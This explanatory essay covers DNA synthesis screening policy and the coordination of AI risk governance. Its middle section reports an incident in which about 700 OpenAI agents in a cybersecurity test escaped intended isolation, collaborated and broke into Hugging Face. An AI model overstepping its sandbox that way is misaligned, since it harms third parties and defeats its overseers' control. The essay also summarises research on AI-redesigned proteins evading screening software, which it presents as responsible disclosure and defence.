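DNA orders reveal much more about a buyer's plans than orders for other laboratory supplies, such as pipettes, which terrorists and legitimate researchers both use. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of DNA orders with more than 200 other points where defenders might intervene, none of which looked as promising. The people who wrote the strategy work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, so they have a stake in the answer.

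### Who makes the rules

Private companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, before governments acted (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Five large DNA makers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and wrote a common protocol for checking orders and customers. The US government published its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. Several other bodies have since taken on part of the work.

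| Body | What it contributes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC | A screening protocol, now in its third version | Its members |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard for making synthetic genes that includes screening | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva | A free screening tool, and a map of the world's DNA makers | Nobody |
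| Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium | A shared classification of more than 1.1 million sequences by risk | Nobody |
| National governments | Guidance, conditions on research money, and a few laws | Depends on the country |

The shared classification addresses an old weakness. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that companies have drawn up their lists of dangerous sequences separately, so a customer refused by one could try another in the hope that its list is shorter. The paper's proposed remedy includes the Common Mechanism, a free tool from IBBIS that experts from four continents helped develop. IBBIS is based in Switzerland partly so that no one mistakes the tool for one country's project.

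### Eighty percent of the market, ten percent of the companies

Measured by market share, the voluntary system has been very successful. IGSC members have an estimated 80% of the world market, according to Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Members include BGI and Tsingke, two of China's largest DNA makers, even though mistrust between the United States and China makes it hard for the two countries to share information about suspicious customers.

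Counting companies gives a much worse result. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported that the companies they bought from did little or no screening, mostly because few of those countries have clear rules about it.

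Both figures can be right, because a few large companies sell most of the DNA. Market share shows how much ordinary business is screened, but an attacker can choose a small company. The number of companies that don't screen is therefore the more worrying figure for defense.

Some companies understandably stay out, because screening mostly protects strangers, while the company that screens pays for staff and software, takes longer to ship and may lose customers to competitors that don't. A company that skips screening also risks little, since investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA back to its maker. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem.

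Checking customers is the expensive part of screening, because good software for comparing sequences is free. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would add between 7% and 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. The lower cost could bring in companies that stayed out because of the expense, but it won't persuade those that see no benefit in screening.

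### Ordering from 38 companies

In 2023, researchers tested the system by ordering genetic material from a dangerous virus in the name of a made-up organization. Of the 38 DNA makers they ordered from, 36 shipped it. IGSC members did hardly any better than the rest. Twelve of the 13 members filled the order, as did 24 of the 25 other companies.

The result was alarming because the members had promised to check both customers and sequences. But the test used orders of one kind from one invented customer, so it doesn't measure how often companies catch other suspicious orders. IFP notes that a published test of DNA makers led to heated debate about its methods. According to IFP, three unpublished studies, developed with help from industry and government, also found screening inadequate against a determined buyer. Staff at Sentinel Bio worked on one of the three. Keeping such studies secret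 avoids helping attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion.

The voluntary system's main flaw here was that no independent party had been checking its members' work. The 2024 US framework had the same flaw because it let companies vouch for their own screening. MANRS at least measured what its members did and could tell them privately when they fell short.

### AI-designed proteins and a joint repair

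Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported a second test, with a much more encouraging outcome, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). They tested whether AI could redesign known harmful proteins so that screening software would no longer recognize them. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The software missed many of the redesigned versions.

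The researchers then told the developers of the screening tools about the problem before they told the public, much as a security researcher does with a software flaw, and worked with them on repairs. After the repairs, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers kept the most sensitive details out of the article, and IBBIS controls who may see them.

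The danger may have been smaller than the computer results suggested. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep working. But those designs came from AI tools from about 2023, and newer tools are better. Zakaria and colleagues cite a later stress test in which some of the updated screening tools did noticeably better than others.

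Voluntary cooperation evidently works well for this kind of repair. The developers knew each other, a flaw in their product was bad for business, and one fix could protect every company that used the tool. The fix did nothing for companies that don't screen, so IFP considers it more urgent to persuade or force those companies to start screening than to catch sequences disguised with AI.

### From guidance to law

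Governments have begun to add compulsory rules, though most of them don't yet apply to the whole market.

| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | A November policy covers purchases with federal life science money, and bills to cover everyone are pending |
| California | A law on DNA makers and manufacturers of DNA-printing machines, signed in September |
| European Union | A proposed law for all sellers and makers, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
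| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance from 2024 |
| New Zealand | A bill to require screening, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national guidance, but some large companies belong to the IGSC |

Most of the foreign entries come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), which reports that the EU expects to adopt its law in 2027. Member states would themselves audit the companies, so the law may require patience, as NIS2 did.

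American policy shows how unstable a rule can be when it depends on the president. The 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, and its first stage was due to begin in April 2025. That May, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

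The new policy is much stricter than the old one. Suppliers must send orders through screening software or services that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. NIST will also test the suppliers with trial orders. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys from an unapproved company can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

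Yet a company that sells only to private customers can ignore all this. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American human-pathogen research has no federal funding. Some companies that serve both kinds of customer will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient, but nothing requires them to.

American rules also affect companies abroad, since the United States accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's DNA purchases. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins hope that market access will spread screening without a treaty. This may work for exporters, but a foreign company that sells only in its own country doesn't risk losing American customers.

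California has gone further than the federal government in one respect, by enacting a binding law, which the governor signed on September 30 (GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) gives the final text). As of May, the bill barred manufacturers from making or selling DNA-printing machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed. States can act without waiting for Congress, but a state rule that relies on a federal standard can quickly go out of date.

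### Whether one careless company undoes the rest

IFP argues, against the weakest-link view, that DNA screening would work well if about 80% of companies did it, provided attackers couldn't tell which ones. It compares screening to Lojack, a hidden car transmitter that Coyne and Goodman also discuss. Auto theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, and IFP expects similar uncertainty about which companies screen to deter people from ordering dangerous DNA.

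A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker picks a company at random. Let *q* be the chance that an order is caught, and *r* the chance that being caught stops the attacker for good. If he is caught but not stopped, he tries again. His chance of eventually succeeding is then (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*(1 − *r*)).

| Companies that screen | If being caught never stops him | If it stops him half the time | If it always stops him |
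|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

If companies only refuse the order, a patient attacker eventually gets what he wants, even when every company screens. If they also report him, IFP is right that partial coverage can help a great deal, and that going from 50% to 80% helps more than going from 20% to 50%. But the last 20% of companies still matter, because bringing them in cuts the attacker's chance of success from 44% to 18% in the middle column.

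The calculation leaves out people who never try because they're afraid of being caught. Counting them would make partial coverage look better. It also applies only if the attacker can't find out who screens. If he can, any coverage short of 100% is useless against him, and the weakest-link view is correct.

Secrecy of this kind is hard to combine with accountability. Honest buyers need to know which companies meet the standard, and careful companies want credit for their efforts. The US Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. IFP had warned against public lists because attackers could use them to pick companies that aren't listed. A law that covers every company in a country largely avoids this problem, since an attacker must then assume that any of them may screen.

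China will have a large influence on whether the world reaches IFP's 80% target. It has about 33% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Even if all three required screening and every company complied, coverage would be 69%, compared with 36% without China. Reaching the target would still take voluntary screening or new laws in other countries.

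### A legal minimum with competing screeners

The best case for a law is that if every company has to screen, none can undercut the others by skipping it. Unusually, many of the companies want a law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require screening, and Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist, IDT and Ginkgo among its supporters. Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes.

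The government can set a legal minimum for screening without screening every order itself. A single government screener would hold a record of what every laboratory was working on, including companies' trade secrets, and research would stop whenever its system failed. The November policy instead lets a supplier choose among screeners that have passed NIST's tests. The screeners can compete on price, speed and how rarely they delay harmless orders, and a supplier can switch if its screener does badly. NTI wants Congress to extend this arrangement to every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

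But competition among screeners doesn't provide a second check, because each order normally goes through only one. If four screeners catch 95% of dangerous orders and a fifth catches 70%, a dangerous order sent to the fifth is six times as likely to get through. Suppliers may even prefer the fifth, because a lenient screener annoys fewer customers. The minimum standard for approval therefore has to be high enough that even the worst approved screener is acceptable, and NIST has to keep testing screeners after approving them. Using NIST's common list of dangerous sequences will help the weaker screeners, though any gap in the list will then affect every screener.

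The objections to a law are mostly about how legislators would write it. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so their support for regulation may be partly self-interested. Mehta and Hopkins share this concern, and suggest public standards and a bigger market in screening services so that small companies needn't build their own systems. They also warn that rules based on fixed lists could become obsolete as AI improves. A law could avoid this by requiring screeners to pass regularly updated tests, instead of specifying which sequences they must look for or which methods they must use.

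Zakaria and colleagues worry that in countries where screening has barely begun, small companies may give up or leave the regulated market if the first rules require the most advanced methods. They would rather start with basic checks and tighten them over time, in what they call a "polycentric" system of several imperfect layers. This is a sensible way to bring in new companies, but until the checks are tightened, an attacker could look for companies that have only basic ones.

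Some lawmakers prefer to keep standards voluntary. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes a bill that would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting standards that companies help write. Better standards would be useful, since companies still disagree about what counts as dangerous. But the IGSC has had a written protocol since 2009, and companies outside it still have little reason to pay for screening.

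### Machines, money and other ways around

Benchtop DNA-printing machines could make order screening less useful, because a laboratory that owns one doesn't need to place an order. They are still uncommon but are getting better at making longer sequences. Under the November policy, federally funded researchers may buy only machines that won't run a job unless a verified screener has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on machines with no internet connection, and recommends certifying them.

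The rule doesn't reach machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this concern in a Science interview, which 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back old machines. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

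The policy makes NIST's new duties subject to available funding, so the agency may also lack the money to carry them out. Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time. If its tests are late or superficial, approval will mean little more than the old self-certification did.

The bills in Congress would give screening a firmer basis than a presidential policy, but they will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. The House bill was introduced only on August 31, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

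Even a good screening law would leave other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. People can alter organisms they already have without ordering a whole genome. Monrad and colleagues accept that new technology could make screening less reliable than they once hoped, and they now also work on the security of contract laboratories and stored pathogens. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

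## Coordinating defense when AI developers are both defenders and sources of risk

AI developers have to guard against their own products as well as their customers, unlike a company that screens DNA orders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models helped researchers prove that PHP had a dangerous flaw, and OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems during a test. Developers are often the first to know about a new danger, and they may also be held responsible for it.

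### Who can set rules, see problems and punish

No single body governs the threats that AI creates. Several share the work, with very different powers.

| Body | What it can set | What it can see | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Rules for their own models, staff and customers | Nearly everything about their own models, little about other people's | Withdraw a model or close a customer's account |
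| Frontier Model Forum | Shared practices that members adopt voluntarily | What members choose to report | Very little |
| Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Test methods and advice | Models that developers agree to submit | Publish results and warn ministers |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Their own tests | What a developer lets them see | Publish results |
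| States | Binding laws | What the law makes companies report | Impose fines or sue |
| Courts | The meaning of the law in a particular case | Evidence that the parties have to hand over | Award damages or order a company to stop |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Evaluators like METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities, can spot a problem early, but only if the developer gives them access. Governments and courts can punish a developer, but they usually learn of a problem after the developer or a victim reports it.

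The European Union has gone furthest toward binding rules. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

American federal policy relies more on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies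 that police themselves can still catch many problems because they know their models best, but outsiders may never learn which problems the companies found and did not fix.

### What developers tell each other

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse the models, and new capabilities that could be dangerous.

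Suppose a criminal asks one company's model to write a convincing email from a hospital's billing department, and another company's model to write a program that copies files. Each request looks harmless by itself. Only someone who could compare both requests would see a plan to rob a hospital. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) compare information in this way for hospitals and banks.

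Developers have a reason to keep quiet that a hospital reporting a break-in doesn't have, because reporting a dangerous capability reveals what their next product can do. A rival could use the report to decide what to build. Antitrust law also limits how far developers can cooperate. They can probably share technical warnings without legal trouble, but an agreement to withhold their models might look like competitors restricting supply.

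The Forum has only a handful of member companies, so they can notice when one of them stops contributing. This was much harder in the government's automated feed, which had hundreds of participants. But the Forum doesn't include the Chinese developers that publish some of the most capable free models, and outsiders can't judge how much the members share because the reports are confidential.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

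In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

Each company could see only part of what had happened. Hugging Face could search its own records for traces of an intruder, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions and messages. In one respect this made the case easier than most, because the organization behind the intrusion was known and could share its records. During the Conficker attack, nobody could question the author.

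OpenAI let a small team from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spend six days on site, and the team then published an account of how the agents had behaved. This was a real success for independent monitoring, because the public learned much more than it would have from a company's own press release. But the investigation required OpenAI's permission, and the next developer may refuse. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need the airline's permission to collect evidence after a plane crash in the United States.

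It is also unclear whom a developer must tell about such a break-in. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. But losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that harms only computers may not qualify.

METR can't punish anyone, so penalties were left to the courts. A public interest law group was the first to sue OpenAI, on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wants the court to prevent a repeat of the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

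Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause such access. Under a state law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm," an argument OpenAI might otherwise make.

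That law removes one defense but doesn't settle the case. The group still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is hard if the company believed it had sealed off the test. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the group, not the company whose systems the agents entered.

California filed its own suit on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI's objection points to a real weakness of enforcement through lawsuits. A state chooses whom to sue and a court decides only the case before it, whereas a regulator can apply one rule to every developer at once.

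Nobody planned this division of labor, yet evaluators investigated and two separate parties went to court within four months. But a developer that opens its files to investigators may be helping future plaintiffs, which could discourage developers from cooperating next time. Aviation partly avoids this problem because American courts can't admit the safety board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though victims can still sue and find their own evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would give developers less reason to keep investigators out.

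### Why the US government heard first about the weak cryptography

In the other case, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at the two companies had separately discovered that some widely used internet cryptography is weaker than people had thought. The weakness is in the mathematics, so repairing a program cannot fix it. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They regard the findings as no immediate threat to the public and are keeping their methods secret.

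The public had already spent a confusing week trying to work out what was wrong.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to survive future quantum computers |
| December 2 | US agencies announce that AI companies have privately disclosed other discoveries, affecting cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urges the most sensitive networks to switch to the new standards faster |
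| December 3 | Britain confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries |

The researchers who found the PHP flaws could report them to PHP's security team. There was no obvious person to contact about a weak mathematical method, because nobody owns such a method and everyone who relies on it has to switch to another.

The companies haven't explained why they called Washington. Both are American, and the NSA employs many mathematicians who can check such a result in secret. NIST writes cryptographic standards that companies use in many other countries. The government can also make its suppliers switch, which pushes the rest of the market to follow. The White House Accord may also have played a part. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminding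 the companies that they had committed in the accord to act responsibly.

Anthropic had handled its lattice research differently. It showed the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, then published them so that anyone could look for mistakes, as Matishak and Martin (2026) describe in *Feds*. This approach let many independent experts check the work, but it was also much safer in this case because the lattice attack had no practical consequences for systems in use.

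The NSA is an awkward first recipient because it also spies on foreign communications. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had been using them. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. He also argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics.

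The December 2 warning is evidence against the worst version of this worry, because an agency that wanted to keep exploiting the weaknesses would be unlikely to urge people to abandon the affected methods. But the companies aren't publishing exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before it warned anyone.

### What this left other countries and maintainers to do

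Even Britain, one of America's closest allies, depended on what Washington chose to share. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to identify the affected algorithms and said questions about who had found the weaknesses were "for NSA". Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines weren't optional.

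Countries without such close ties to American intelligence had only the public statements to go on, as did most of the volunteers who maintain free cryptographic software. Cloudflare, a large internet company, got a briefing, and its chief executive advised people to assume that both of the main methods used on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, instead tried to infer which methods were affected from the algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. NIST named no algorithms in its own statement on December 3. Soghoian adds that the academics who knew more risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

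Some maintainers acted without waiting for an explanation. OpenNET's *Anthropic и OpenAI выявили проблемы в классических криптоалгоритмах* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, free software for logging in to remote computers, changed the type of key it creates by default and gave preference to a method that includes post-quantum protection. This shows how quickly polycentric defense can work when nobody has to order or approve a change. But if every project guesses separately, some will guess wrong, and programs that need to communicate may end up preferring different methods.

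The official messages made the threat harder to assess. The NSA described the discoveries as a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true, because a weakness may endanger a diplomat's messages long before it endangers anyone's bank account. Even so, cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight American companies that had backed the government's call to hurry, and their support may have added to the alarm.

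Keeping the methods secret was clearly right, but refusing to name the affected algorithms is harder to defend. Chainguard found one of the PHP flaws overnight after hearing only that PHP had a problem, so skilled attackers could learn a lot from the NSA's list of algorithms. Many honest maintainers lacked the time or training to interpret that list. Still, naming the affected algorithms would have helped attackers focus by confirming which guess was right.

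The government could have briefed a few key maintainers in confidence. The PHP secret leaked after nearly 100 vendors shared it, but a dozen people who each have a 99% chance of keeping quiet would all do so 89% of the time. Some useful advice doesn't require sharing a secret. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, warns that cryptography is changing faster than people are used to. Agility means building systems so that their owners can replace one algorithm without replacing everything else.

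### The Paris Call and a line to Beijing

Governments have begun to create other channels for warnings about AI. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported. The call has no deadlines and sets no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

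A country like Canada could benefit from alerts that don't pass through an intelligence agency first. But the cryptography case came less than a month after the signing. The two companies had both signed, yet they described working closely with only one government, which wasn't a signer. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each company decide when to accept an outside test.

Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the US government had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, because Beijing might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. It is less suited to sharing secrets like the cryptographic weaknesses. Chinese banks may rely on the same mathematics as American ones, but a warning to them would also reach China's codebreakers.

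### The case for and against one central body

Scholars were debating how to organize AI governance well before these cases. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of international institutions. They define centralization as the degree to which a set of AI issues falls under one umbrella organization.

They see two main advantages in a central body. The first is that it has more power to make rules consistent. Countries encouraged the use of HFCs under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, even though these chemicals are potent greenhouse gases, and it took decades to remove the contradiction. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The second advantage is that a central body costs less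 to take part in, since a poor country can send an expert to one set of meetings more easily than to twenty.

The main disadvantage is that negotiation is slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force. OpenAI went from its founding to the cryptography announcement in about the same time. Negotiations also take longer as more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties.

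Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body could be brittle. Companies would have only one organization to lobby, and a public failure there might discredit later attempts. They admit that having many bodies doesn't prevent capture either, since a rich company can send people to every forum.

Strict rules also tend to drive countries away. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval. Several smaller agreements might do better, because a powerful country can accept one while refusing the others. The Paris Call is a discouraging example, since its organizers asked for little and the two countries that matter most still didn't join.

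Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to organize themselves. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR, the plaintiffs and the OpenSSH developers each took on part of the work without a central plan, but the government and the companies had to clarify their own confusing announcements within days.

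### Shared resources and private regulators

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to companies and the state and too little to groups that run shared AI resources themselves. His classification pairs five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with the tasks in Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles, giving 40 combinations. An institution can be strong in one, such as monitoring who uses a shared computer, and weak in another, such as settling disputes about it.

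Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but argues that storing, documenting and checking it uses up effort, so somebody has to keep contributing. This argument fits defense fairly well. A shared collection of safety tests would help every small developer, but people must write new tests as models learn to pass the old ones. He names free riding as one danger for such projects, along with a shortage of computing power and "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open while keeping important parts closed.

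The classification is more useful for building shared defenses than for stopping a dangerous model. Several of Ostrom's principles depend on knowing who the users are, and nobody knows who has downloaded a freely available model.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, have proposed licensed private regulators instead. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid. It would license private companies to design the tests and rules. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would audit them and cancel the license of any regulator that failed. The NIST-tested screeners in the new American DNA policy work in a similar way.

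Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and revise their tests faster than a ministry could, but they would be working for the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies paid by banks gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned to factories, were paid from a central fund and faced spot checks. The factories then polluted less. A government could assign and pay AI regulators in the same way.

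### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Polycentric governance improves largely through trial and error. When a neighbor stole water, the farmers of Castellón could fine him a few pennies and adjust their rules for the next drought. Even a licensed regulator would lose its license only after making a serious mistake. That is too late if the regulator approved a model that can help someone break into thousands of hospitals, and the developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a court can withdraw every copy.

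Releasing models is a weakest-link task, so one developer's failure can be enough for the whole system to fail badly. Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralized system fails badly only if all its parts fail at once, but that may be true only of other tasks, such as making rules or producing warnings.

The danger isn't remote, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at about three months in late 2025. In November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka. As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The previous version had scored 33%,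 so the removal undid only a small part of the improvement between versions.

Supporters of a polycentric approach can reply that a lead of a few months still gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have anything comparable. How much this helps depends on how fast people install the fixes. The table below shows what share of vulnerable systems would still be unpatched when an equally capable open model appeared, if the number of unpatched systems halved at regular intervals.

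| Time to halve the number of vulnerable systems | After a 3-month lead | After a 6-month lead | After a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 18 months | 89% | 79% | 63% |

Conficker infections took about 18 months to halve. At that rate, even a full year's lead would leave most systems exposed. Faster patching helps defenders much more than a slightly longer lead, and many independent organizations have to do their own patching.

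Cryptography is harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Whitehouse expects that only national security agencies will be able to use the new weaknesses. If he is wrong, a delay of a few months would protect few of the systems that switch last.

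A central authority that could forbid releases would address the problem more directly, but it could also make the wrong decision. Suppose a reviewer approves 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones. Adding a second reviewer whose mistakes are independent helps or hurts depending on the rule for combining their decisions.

| Who must approve a release | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
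|---|---|---|
| One central reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two reviewers | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two reviewers | 36% | 1% |

Having several authorities is safer than having one if each can veto a release, but more dangerous if a developer needs approval from only one of them. The current arrangement is mostly the dangerous kind, because in many places a developer can decide on its own to publish a model. The PHP team found that vetoes can also block repairs, so it makes sense to require wide agreement for publishing weights but not for fixing flaws. Requiring several approvals would add less safety if the reviewers used the same tests.

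The other risk is capture. A body that could forbid any model would be very useful to a company that wanted to keep out competitors, or to a government that wanted the best models for its own spies. Even the much weaker arrangement in the cryptography case left one government with a lot of control over what everyone else learned.

No such authority could work without China. An American ban wouldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi, and a Chinese ban wouldn't bind Meta. The two governments could each forbid dangerous releases at home and agree to check each other's compliance, without creating a world regulator. But each would have to let the other's inspectors examine some of its most valuable technology, and in 2009 China refused outside inspection even of its greenhouse gas emissions.
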